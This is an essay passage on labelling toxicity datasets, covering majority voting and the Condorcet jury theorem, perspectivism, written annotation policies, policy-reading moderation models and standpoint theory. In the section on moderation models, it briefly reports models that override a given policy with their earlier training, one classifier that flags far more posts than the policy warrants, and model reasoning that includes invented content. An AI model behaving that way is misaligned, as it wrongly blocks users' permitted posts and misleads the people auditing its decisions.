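The French philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical argument for voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that his theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance *p* of finding it, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

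For five annotators, we add up the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If each annotator is right 70% of the time, this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes matters worse:

| Each annotator is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
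|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 21% |

*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) applied this formula to cheap online labelling and also considered annotators of unequal skill. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority label is right 78.8% of the time, so a dataset maker who knew which annotator was best would do slightly better to rely on that annotator alone.

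Sheng and colleagues tested how collecting several labels per example affects classifiers. They took 12 datasets with known answers, hid the answers, and simulated annotators who answered correctly with a fixed probability. The extra labels often produced better classifiers, especially when the examples were expensive to obtain. But this experiment requires known answers, and a toxicity dataset has none except the labels that annotators gave it.

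### Where toxicity labelling breaks the assumptions

Annotators probably beat chance on most comments, since most are plainly harmless or abusive. But they may not beat chance on benevolent stereotypes, which Cercas Curry and colleagues expect people to miss. If only 40% of annotators recognise the sexism in a polite remark, adding more annotators makes the majority label more likely to be wrong.

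The independence assumption is a bigger problem, because annotators who never meet can still make the same mistakes for the same reasons, such as a vague instruction, the lack of surrounding conversation or a stereotype they all grew up with. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large groups are still fallible but do better than small ones.

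Suppose a dataset has 600 comments. On 500 of them, each annotator is right 80% of the time. The other 100 are misleading, and each annotator is right about them only 20% of the time. Overall, each annotator is right about 420 comments, or 70%. Condorcet's formula, applied to that 70% average, gives 84% accuracy for a majority of five, but the majority will actually be right about only 477 comments (79%). Even an enormous panel will be right about only 500 (83%). On the misleading comments, a single annotator gets about 20 right, a panel of five about six, and an enormous panel none. Showing annotators the conversation might help with these comments, but hiring more annotators would not.

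The theorem's remaining assumption is that there is a correct answer, which does not require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answer could even be a social construction, as long as it does not depend on the vote itself. So the theorem could apply if "toxic" means that most women who use a forum would leave it, but not if it means whatever most annotators call toxic.

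According to the encyclopedia, voters may also be answering different questions. In a presidential election, some may ask who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Under Perspective's definition, one annotator can likewise vote on whether a comment is rude and another on whether it would make someone leave the discussion. Voters may also want different things. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, models elections in which voters' interests partly conflict, and finds that in some circumstances even a very large majority can't be relied on to choose an unambiguously better option.

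### Who is on the panel?

A vote can also miss a group's views because the panel is small. Suppose a targeted group makes up 10% of the annotator pool and five people, chosen at random, label each comment. The chance that none of the five belongs to the group is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that exactly one does is 33%, and the chance that exactly two do is 7%. The group has a majority on less than 1% of panels.

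A larger panel is more likely to include someone from the group but less likely to give the group a majority. With 15 annotators, the chance that the group is absent falls to 21%, and its chance of a majority falls to about three in 100,000. To have at least a 95% chance of including at least one member, a dataset maker needs 29 annotators per comment.

Now suppose that everyone in the group finds a certain kind of remark toxic and nobody else does. If the dataset contains 1,000 such remarks, majority voting will label only about nine of them toxic. Averaging does better because, although the label for any one remark will usually be 0 or 0.2, the labels across all 1,000 will average about 0.1, the true share of the pool that objects. Fleisig and colleagues likewise criticize majority voting because it always discards the less popular opinions rather than discarding opinions at random.

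Real groups are rarely unanimous, and a group's absence from a panel matters less if its opinions are much like everyone else's. But panels are not random samples. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, were disproportionately white and young. They add that dataset makers often don't limit how many comments one person may label, so a few prolific workers can dominate a dataset.

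### An opinion poll of one pool

If there is no truth about toxicity beyond people's opinions, the arithmetic still works, but *p* now stands for the share of the pool that would call a comment toxic. Suppose 40% of the pool would call "women need to be protected" toxic. A majority vote by a panel of five will then label it toxic 32% of the time. For a comment this disputed, a second panel from the same pool would give the opposite label to the first 43% of the time, even though the procedure is the same.

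A larger panel would reduce the role of luck, but it would only make the label more likely to match the majority opinion of that pool. If the dataset maker recruited women who use the forum, and 60% of them called the remark toxic, larger panels would converge on the opposite label. Changing the instructions could have the same effect.

A consensus label is an estimate of the most common opinion among one group of annotators following one set of instructions. It is useful if the annotators resemble the site's users and the site wants to know what those users think. However, it is weak evidence about whether people are right to find a remark offensive, because the annotators may share a prejudice.

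### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels can be legitimate readings, and that dataset makers should keep them instead of averaging them. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two versions. *Weak* perspectivists collect many opinions about each item but reduce them to one label. *Strong* perspectivists keep all the labels when they train or test a model.

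Weak perspectivism is close to ordinary consensus labelling, but done more carefully. For example, a dataset maker can recruit at least 12 annotators and keep a comment only if its majority is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, ten out of 12 would have to agree. This makes the remaining labels more dependable, but it throws away the disputed comments, which are the ones moderators most need help with.

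Another weak method gives more weight to reliable annotators. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published an influential version in 1979. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) describes it as treating each item's true label as hidden and estimating the labels and each annotator's error rates together. If Ana is the only annotator who regularly objects to benevolent sexism, the method will tend to rate her as unreliable and give her labels less weight. That is sensible if she is careless, but not if she is right about something the others miss.

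*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes weak and strong perspectivism as beliefs about truth. The weak version assumes that a correct answer exists and that some annotators come closer to it, while the strong version holds that several valid answers coexist. It is better to keep these beliefs separate from the choice of whether to combine labels. Someone who thinks there is one right answer may keep every label because the majority could be wrong, and someone who disagrees may still take a vote because the site needs a rule.

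Low agreement doesn't show which belief is right, since annotators also disagree on plainly factual questions. Basile and colleagues cite a kappa of 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity.

### Models that keep the disagreement

The simplest strong method is to train a model on *soft labels*, the shares of annotators who objected, as Wulczyn and colleagues did. If three of ten annotators call a comment toxic, a model that gives it a score of *q* receives this penalty during training:

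penalty = −[0.3 ln q + 0.7 ln(1 − q)]

The penalty is smallest when *q* is 0.3, so training pushes the score towards the share of annotators who objected. With the majority's label, the penalty would be −ln(1 − q), which pushes the score towards 0. The idea of training on all the labels is older than perspectivism. In 2008, Sheng and colleagues noted that majority voting loses information about uncertainty, and suggested entering an example into the training data once under each label it had received, with a weight for each copy.

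A soft label doesn't record who objected, so a score of 0.3 could mean that most women objected or that a few people of each sex did. Other models therefore predict each annotator's label separately. One design processes every comment with a shared network and gives each annotator their own final layer, trained on the comments that person labelled, so it might predict "toxic" for Ana and "not toxic" for Ben. This becomes impractical with thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few comments. Newer models instead represent each annotator by a list of numbers learned from their labels, so that people who label alike have similar lists. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found that the most successful models share information between annotators in a similar way. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) investigates whether these models work equally well for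 people who label few comments or whose labels are unusual.

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, propose a model that predicts both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators set the level of predicted disagreement above which a comment goes to a person for review. The framework also measures the model's uncertainty with a technique called conformal prediction. At a confidence level of 90%, the technique produces a set of possible labels that contains the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new comments resemble those used to calibrate it. If the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the classification is uncertain.

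This is a good answer to the objection that a moderator needs one verdict, because a disputed comment can wait while the site deals with the obvious ones. But "correct" here still means matching the label in the dataset, and the human reviewer still needs a standard for deciding.

### What should the models be tested against?

If researchers train a model on everyone's labels but test it against the majority's, they cannot tell whether it learned from the disagreement between annotators. Suppose that 30% of annotators find a comment toxic, and one model gives it a score of 0.3 while another gives it 0. At a threshold of 0.5, both models match the majority and look equally accurate, although only the first score reflects the disagreement. The test also counts it as an error when a model correctly predicts a dissenting annotator's label.

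*It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know It* (Basile, 2020) illustrated the problem by simulating ten annotators, split evenly between two backgrounds, who labelled 1,000 items. Basile varied how often the annotators made mistakes and how often the right label depended on their background. When background mattered more, a classifier's accuracy on majority labels reflected the task's difficulty less well. Training and testing a separate classifier for each annotator made the effect of difficulty much clearer.

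The simulation shows that majority labels can fail to distinguish difficulty from subjectivity if both are present. Basile took this as evidence that every annotator's opinion matters, but the simulation doesn't show that toxicity is subjective, because it assumed from the start that each background had its own right answers.

Fleisig and colleagues reported in 2024 that most perspectivist papers still used majority labels for evaluation. Researchers have since developed more alternatives, such as comparing the predicted share of annotators who chose each label with the actual share, or scoring predictions for each annotator separately. But Khurana and colleagues examined 64 papers and found none that explicitly tested whether a model could distinguish an ambiguous comment from a clear one that people can judge differently. None tested how to present disagreement to users without making the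 system less usable.

### Is it noise or a minority opinion?

One objection to perspectivism is that it preserves mistakes along with opinions. Suppose nobody in the pool objects to a comment, but each annotator has a 10% chance of clicking "toxic" by accident. The share of "toxic" labels will average 10%, the same as for the remarks that offended a tenth of the pool. A majority vote removes nearly all of the accidents and objections, while a soft label keeps them.

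Checking whether annotators repeat their own labels would help to distinguish objections from slips, since an objection is more likely to recur. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such checks instead of removing annotators who disagree with the rest. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time.

In *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, Valette (2024) objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An annotator may honestly report her reaction, but that reaction may depend on whether she is tired, hungry or worried about the future. Valette argues that some of the variation perspectivists value may come from bad working conditions, since annotation is repetitive, lonely and poorly paid. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every difference as a perspective. Checking whether an annotator labels consistently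 would not fully answer it, because an exhausted annotator may be exhausted every day.

Valette prefers slower, more reflective work on larger units of text, such as all the tweets of someone known to post hate regularly. This might capture hateful posts that contain no hateful words, but it would also include the person's unrelated posts, such as those about football.

### Is a bigoted reading just another perspective?

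A more serious objection is that perspectivism may treat prejudice as a valid point of view. Basile wrote that when people differ over what is offensive, "all the opinions of the annotators are correct", and that a dataset should consider them equally. In the survey by Sap and colleagues, people with more racist beliefs judged anti-Black posts to be less racist, and by Basile's principle their judgments are as correct as anyone else's.

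Perspectivists can reply that they can keep a label without endorsing it. A researcher studying prejudice needs to know that some people saw nothing wrong with a post. Strong perspectivism as a method also doesn't require Basile's principle, because someone can record a reading and still think it is mistaken.

That reply works better for an archive than for a filter. Suppose three of ten annotators deny that a post is racist because they agree with it, so its soft label is 0.7. If a model learns to give the post that score, a site using Coral's default threshold of 0.8 will publish it without a warning. A model trained on majority votes would score it near 1, and the site would intervene. But if seven of the ten agreed with the post, the majority label would be "not toxic", while the soft label would at least record that three people objected. Majority voting therefore keeps the prejudices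 of a few annotators out of a dataset's labels, but not prejudices that most of them share.

Most perspectivists would probably accept some limits. Khurana and colleagues, who want models to represent minority views, say that a demand to exclude a group from society has only one valid reading. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement about which readings to allow and cannot be derived from the labels.

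### Assumptions that both sides share

Someone labelling a picture of a bird may reasonably choose "bird" or "painting" but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues argue that, for toxicity, supporters of consensus and perspectivists both rarely say where acceptable disagreement ends, whether a correct answer exists, or whose opinions should count for more. The 2026 survey by Xu and Jurgens found a similar gap in tests of fairness, where researchers report how accurate their models are for different groups but seldom say what result would be fair.

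Giving every annotator equal weight, as majority voting does, is already an answer to these questions. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of options from "democratic" to "expert-driven". A community setting its own norms should hear from all its members, but untrained people should not outvote doctors on how to read a medical scan. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience as a possible kind of expertise, so a dataset maker may have to decide whether judging toxicity is more like setting a community norm or making a diagnosis.

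Even if each user had a personal filter, a site would still have to decide whether to let a white supremacist use one that hides news of civil-rights victories and shows racist jokes.

Fleisig and colleagues want dataset makers to state their choices openly, because boundaries that emerge from a vote are hard to identify and contest. If a man asks why a site hid his remark about protecting women, the site can tell him that most annotators objected to similar remarks, but it can't tell him which rule he broke.

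## Can a written policy supply the viewpoint?

To tell the man which rule he broke, the site needs a written rule, and the people who label its training data have to follow it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation. Annotators apply the dataset maker's guidelines and set their own opinions aside. If comments that portray women as helpless are toxic under the guidelines, Ben should label them toxic even if he agrees with them. In descriptive annotation, the dataset maker asks annotators for their own judgement, and the labels work like a survey of their beliefs.

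Röttger and colleagues think the choice of method should depend on what the dataset is for. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive ones. They complain that most dataset makers choose neither method, so their labels neither capture a range of beliefs nor reflect one belief consistently.

The choice also affects what disagreement between annotators means. In a descriptive dataset, it may reflect a real difference in belief. In a prescriptive one, it means that an annotator has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the dataset maker should fix the problem. Wang and colleagues therefore consider a single label per comment appropriate for prescriptive datasets but counterproductive for descriptive ones.

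### How much guidance do annotators need?

Röttger and colleagues tested the two methods on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled every post as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
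| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The control group was asked to apply criteria, but its members agreed with each other no more than the people giving their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. With so little guidance, the control group probably relied on their own views. Only the detailed guidelines produced high agreement.

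Ross, Rist and colleagues had already found in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) that a short definition does little. During the European refugee crisis, they collected German tweets with hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome and showed 20 of them to 56 people. Of these people, 25 saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale of 1 to 6.

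Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Twitter's rule prohibited attacks on people for reasons including their ethnicity or religion, but it didn't explain what counts as an attack. Ross and colleagues give the example "the refugees will live off our money", which is a generalisation and perhaps unfair, but not clearly hate speech. The six researchers, who knew the existing definitions well, reached an alpha of only 0.38 on a larger set of tweets.

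The definition did affect what people wanted to ban. Those who saw it would have banned 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not. Ross and colleagues infer that people partly adopted the definition as their own opinion. Some may instead have thought the question was about Twitter's existing rules, since they had just read one of them. Either way, a dataset maker who shows annotators a policy can't treat their answers as independent evidence that the policy is good.

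*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) offers further evidence that written criteria change what people are judging. Annotators labelled 400 tweets with and without criteria. The criteria increased agreement, but labels made with them matched labels made without them even less than the labels made without criteria matched one another. If the criteria had only removed careless mistakes, we would expect the two sets of labels to be more alike.

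High agreement may also take training. The 36 annotators for *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets in several languages, practised on batches of 100 posts and started labelling the main sample only after their alpha reached 0.7, so their agreement partly reflects this requirement.

### Laws as instructions

Hate speech laws might make good annotation guidelines, because people draft them carefully and lawyers train for years to apply them. Korre (2025), in *Detection and Computational Analysis of Internet Hate Speech*, tested this with 100 tweets that crowd workers had already labelled hateful towards women or immigrants. Three experts judged whether each tweet was prosecutable under the laws of Greece, Italy and the UK. One was a doctoral student in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one had a master's degree in European law. The work took about ten hours, including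 three hours to read and summarise the laws.

| Law | Average Cohen's kappa | All say prosecutable | Experts split | All say not prosecutable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 0.19 | 4 | 48 | 48 |
| Italy | 0.42 | 9 | 33 | 58 |
| UK | 0.43 | 8 | 33 | 59 |

These kappas are not directly comparable with those of Röttger and colleagues, because Korre's sample left out the harmless tweets on which agreement is easy. But the experts still disagreed on a third to a half of the tweets. They had the most trouble deciding whether a tweet could incite violence against a group, which they could rarely tell from the text alone.

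One tweet read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought the demand did not necessarily have a racial motive. The third considered the political climate and the proposed wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the tweet prosecutable. Korre thinks neither reading has to be wrong and that the guidelines should have said whether to consider political context. The instructions, which *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) reproduces, asked only whether each tweet was prosecutable under each law.

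A court could hear evidence about the author and the circumstances, and a higher court could overrule it. A dataset maker who borrows a law gets its wording without these procedures. The law may also have gaps. According to Korre, the Italian law overlooks gender, so tweets attacking women may fall outside it even if they would be punishable in Greece or the UK. If three lawyers all labeled a misogynistic tweet "not prosecutable" under Italian law, their agreement would not be evidence that it was harmless.

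### Settling a dispute before anyone labels

Codebooks, the written instructions for a labelling project, often include rules for types of comment that a general definition leaves in doubt. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote a codebook for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study of arguments about AI on Reddit. They used Perspective's definition of toxicity but added that a post criticising AI or the companies behind it counts as toxic only if it is rude or insulting.

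Suppose someone calmly accuses an AI company of building its products from stolen art. An employee of the company might find the accusation unreasonable and leave the discussion, so an annotator could plausibly call it toxic under Perspective's definition. Under the boundary rule, it is non-toxic. The rule rests on a judgement about whose discomfort matters, which the researchers made before they labelled any posts. That judgement seems right to anyone who thinks people should be free to criticise companies, even if the criticism drives some employees away. But a forum for AI developers could adopt the opposite rule, and annotators might apply it just as consistently.

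Three researchers independently labelled 766 posts. For the 382 posts from communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, Fleiss's kappa was 0.69 before they discussed disagreements. This is high for toxicity labelling, but the researchers still had to decide when criticism becomes rude. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.60 to 0.83.

Under the codebook, a post can also be toxic because it attacks an AI system, though it is debatable whether rudeness to a chatbot matters. Zhang and colleagues report that 4.4% of posts in general AI communities are toxic, but 67.5% of those posts mainly attack AI systems or companies. Excluding them would lower the rate to about 1.4%.

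### Models that read the policy

With an ordinary classifier, a site that changes its policy has to collect new labels and retrain the model. Some newer models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, instead take the policy as input along with the comment. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for new kinds of harm and for sites that have too few examples to train a classifier. *AdaGuard* (2026) takes a list of policies, which may not have been in its training data, and gives a separate verdict on each.

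The difficulty is getting a model to apply the policy rather than a general notion of what is offensive. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on policies that contradict one another. The same comment might violate a strict hate speech policy but comply with a permissive one, so the model could get both labels right only by using the text of each policy.

This method requires very clear policies. The researchers drafted each policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automated system then labelled the same comments under both versions. People reviewed only the comments that received different labels and revised the policy until the two sets of labels nearly matched, so they avoided labelling most of the training data by hand. On policies and comments kept out of training, the model's F1 score was 90% for toxicity, 91% for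 hate speech and 73% for harassment. F1 is high only if a classifier catches most violations and raises few false alarms.

The researchers achieved this clarity partly by excluding hard questions about what an author intended and whether a claim is true. They also defined toxicity narrowly, as incivility towards other people in the conversation. Under such a policy, an annotator or a model could not use the author's intention to distinguish an activist's "queer" from a bigot's.

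OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. In a test with several policies at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b got every policy right for 46.3% of the items.

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave newer models the written policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled themselves. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the violations, and 55% of the posts it flagged were violations. Bluesky's own system caught only 12% but raised no false alarms. Fewer than 30 of the random posts were violations, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Detailed rules helped the models,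 as they do human annotators, and roughly halved the number of posts flagged. For the best model, past moderation decisions worked about as well as the full policy but cost more to use.

### What the models still decide for themselves

Models given the same written policy can differ in how strictly they apply it. Zhang and colleagues gave eight language models the same codebook and compared the models' labels with those of the researchers, who had marked 112 of the 766 posts as toxic. The reported accuracy figures imply that GLM-4-32B flagged about 58 posts and GPT-5-mini about 220. GPT-5.4-mini matched the researchers' labels best, with a kappa of 0.72, and they used it to label the remaining posts, about 336,000.

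Some of this variation probably comes from what models learned before they saw the policy. *LPG* (2026) warns that models allowed to reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety judgements from earlier training. Korre likewise found that language models given the text of a hate speech law often relied more on their previous training than on the text. Even a model designed to accept any policy can be far too strict. *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces a small classifier that answers yes-or-no questions about criteria the user supplies. When Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of the random posts, while the researchers had flagged 2.7%.

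Models may also apply the same rule differently. One Bluesky post made a crude remark about Christ and then directed it at the reader. One model labelled the post intolerant because it targeted Christian beliefs, and another labelled it rude because of its language. Two of the researchers reviewed cases like this and judged which model had made the better decision. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.27, compared with 0.81 for the researchers' original labels for the posts. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, they agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time.

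### Consistent labels can still be wrong

With a written policy, Ana and Ben have to decide whether a comment breaks a rule. They can agree that it does even if Ana thinks the rule is fair and Ben thinks it is absurd. A high kappa is therefore good evidence that annotators understood the rule the same way, but no evidence that the rule is a good one. If a white supremacist forum banned news of civil-rights victories, annotators could apply the ban with almost perfect agreement. Chakrabarti and colleagues say explicitly that, for training their model, it doesn't matter whether a policy's verdicts are wise.

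A written policy does make its viewpoint easier to challenge, as Röttger and colleagues point out. The man who wrote "women need to be protected" could argue that the site's rule is wrong, or that it does not apply because he was discussing shelters for abused wives. But first he needs to know which rule the site applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually record only the label, so the link between a comment and the guideline behind its label is lost. Models can explain each decision. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that explains how it applied a custom policy and which categories a comment violated, so that people can audit its decisions. But such explanations are not always reliable. OpenAI warns that its model's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it received.

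No policy anticipates every comment. If a site prohibits "comments that portray women as weak", annotators still have to decide whether "women need to be protected" does so. If the site instead prohibits saying that women need protection, the answer is clear, but the rule also covers discussion of shelters and misses "women are safer at home". Exceptions and further rules would help, but they make the policy longer. Majumdar and colleagues count about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's.

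People can answer a factual question, such as whether a comment describes women as weak, differently from the question of whether the comment breaks a rule, as in the dress-code experiment. If annotators are asked only factual questions to avoid interpretation, the labels worked out from their answers can therefore differ from their own judgments about the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that models trained on factual answers make notable errors when judging whether something breaks the rule.

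Even experienced moderators with shared rules disagree. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that about one in seven was part of a dispute. Nearly half of the disputed actions came from cases involving a bot, which had often removed something harmless because of a keyword. The rest came from disputes among people, often over trolling or harassment, where the poster's intention was unclear.

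The researchers also gave language models each community's rules and asked them to predict the final decision from the comment alone. The best model scored 0.61 out of 1 on cases that human moderators had not disputed, but only about 0.51 on disputes between moderators, little better than chance. A dataset maker can refer such cases to whoever wrote the policy, but the label then depends on that person's judgement as well as the written rule.

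## Do targeted groups and activists judge toxicity better?

When a written policy doesn't settle a case, a dataset maker could leave the judgement to people who probably know more than most about the abuse in question. Women may notice sexism in the statement "women need to be protected" that men overlook, and so may activists of either sex who have studied how employers use the idea.

If targeted groups and activists judge toxicity better, their labels deserve more weight even when most ordinary annotators disagree. Some people argue instead that targeted groups should decide because the comments affect them most. That is a claim about authority, and it could be true even if these groups judged toxicity no better than anyone else.

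### What standpoint theorists claim

Since the 1970s, feminist philosophers and sociologists have argued that oppressed people can understand some things about society better than others do. Philosophers call this view standpoint theory. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, separates several claims that its supporters make, including these:

- Knowledge is socially situated, so what people know depends partly on their position in society.
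- Some marginalised positions give people an advantage in understanding certain subjects, such as their own oppression.
- A standpoint is an achievement. People reach it by thinking critically about how society works, often together with others, and nobody has one just by belonging to a group.

Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, uses an example from the philosopher Briana Toole to distinguish an advantage from a standpoint. Elsabeth uses a wheelchair and has classes on the top floors of a college building, so she often waits for a lift and then for somebody to open a door. Janie can use the stairs and has never noticed a problem. If the college surveys its students about accessibility, Elsabeth will give more useful answers. But she learned this just by getting to class, so Milanovich thinks she has an advantage but not yet a standpoint. She could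 develop one by working out with others why people put up with such buildings, and perhaps by realising that any shame she feels about her body comes from society's ideals.

Likewise, the woman whose manager kept her off the better-paid night shift has evidence of what can happen when people believe women need protection. If she and other women work out how that belief has kept them in worse jobs, they have begun to develop a standpoint, and she may recognise the same idea in a comment about sport or politics. Another woman at the same firm may share her social position but agree with the manager, and so lack the standpoint.

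*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) gives an example similar to the remark about women. A Black woman with the relevant standpoint may recognise "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype, although it sounds like praise. Cercas Curry and colleagues expect ordinary annotators to miss such stereotypes. If standpoint theorists are right, chosen annotators should therefore help most where a majority vote is least reliable.

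### Can outsiders understand?

Most standpoint theorists deny that oppressed people automatically know better, since some oppressed people sincerely believe in their own inferiority. But Tilton thinks that many have committed themselves to the opposite mistake, that privileged people can never really understand an oppression they don't experience. The argument has two premises:

1. Nobody can achieve a marginalised group's standpoint without being marginalised in that way.
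2. Without the standpoint, there are important things about the group's oppression that a person cannot know.
3. Privileged people therefore cannot know these things, however hard they try.

Tilton compares two white feminists to show that the conclusion is false. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published a groundbreaking account of rape as a means of social control. As the activist and scholar Angela Davis pointed out, Brownmiller also relied on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. Gerda Lerner had already criticised that myth in 1972 and explained how it harmed Black women too. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but Lerner, who was also white, avoided it.

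If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is too, and Tilton rejects the first. It would be arbitrary, Tilton argues, to call an understanding of racism a standpoint when a Black woman reaches it but not when Lerner does. On this view, men can achieve a feminist standpoint. Tilton adds that accepting the argument would give privileged people an excuse for ignorance, since nobody can blame them for failing to learn what they cannot know.

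A dataset maker therefore has no good reason to bar men from labelling sexism. But one historian's insight doesn't show how common such insight is, and a dataset maker who hires strangers has to rely on probabilities. Tilton agrees that marginalised people have better everyday evidence about their oppression and more incentive to understand it. Group membership could still be a useful clue to good judgement, even though it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

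### A group's majority or its activists?

A dataset maker who wants to know how the remark about protecting women looks from women's standpoint could ask a representative sample of women and take a vote, or ask feminist activists. Philosophers disagree about which method would capture a standpoint.

Liam Kofi Bright, whom Milanovich criticises, defines a marginalised group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority if all the group's members voted. He worries that describing a standpoint as something to be achieved lets educated people decide in advance what the group ought to think, so that achieving it means coming to agree "with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think".

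Milanovich replies that a majority of an oppressed group may hold false or prejudiced beliefs, including about themselves. If 60% of women in a town thought that women need protecting, Bright would have to call the remark unobjectionable from their standpoint. Bright also appeals to Condorcet's theorem to argue that the group's majority is likely to be right. But the theorem holds only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which is doubtful when the voters grew up with the stereotype they are judging.

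Bright's worry still matters for anyone recruiting activists. Milanovich acknowledges that standpoint theorists don't agree on how people achieve a standpoint, so there is no accepted test for having one. If a dataset maker counts only people who object to benevolent stereotypes as experts on sexism, those experts' objections are not evidence that the stereotypes are sexist.

Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that a standpoint is an achievement and apply this to annotation. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when developers suppress relevant disagreement without good reason. For example, if only one of five annotators understands a coded insult, a majority vote discards the only informed label. Discarding that label is a mistake even if there is a fact about what the insult means, so the argument does not depend on toxicity being subjective.

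Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that hiring more people from the targeted group is not the solution, because the new annotators may never have had the chance to develop the relevant standpoint. The dataset would then still lack the group's insight, but its makers would wrongly be confident that they had included it. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend working with community leaders and advocacy organisations, and asking annotators to justify their labels. The advice is sensible, but dataset makers still have to decide which organisations speak for a community and which disagreements are relevant.

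### Comparing the labels

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared tweets labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers not selected for expertise. The crowd workers objected to tweets more often than the activists did. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) note in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that this happened even though both groups received training.

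*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes the crowd workers as more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist, which assumes that the activists were right. They may have been, since people who study racism should be better at distinguishing it from rudeness, but the difference in labels doesn't show that they were. Experts' labels can also produce biased models. The same paper mentions a classifier, trained on labels from experts, that flagged tweets in language associated with Black Americans as sexist almost twice as often as tweets in language associated with white Americans. The choice of training tweets may have contributed.

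Akhtar and colleagues (2021) described a dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration that can be used to compare a targeted group's judgments with those of outsiders. Three Muslim immigrants in the UK and a control group of three others labelled every tweet for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes (*SemEval-2023 Task 11*, 2023). The control group were researchers with a Western background (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, 2025).

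All six annotators agreed on 69% of the tweets, but most of the tweets were harmless, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.35.

The dataset keeps the two groups' labels separate, so researchers can study tweets the groups labelled differently. However, the groups differed in religion, migration history and probably profession, and any of these could explain why their labels differ. With only three people in each group, one unusually strict annotator could also make a whole group look strict.

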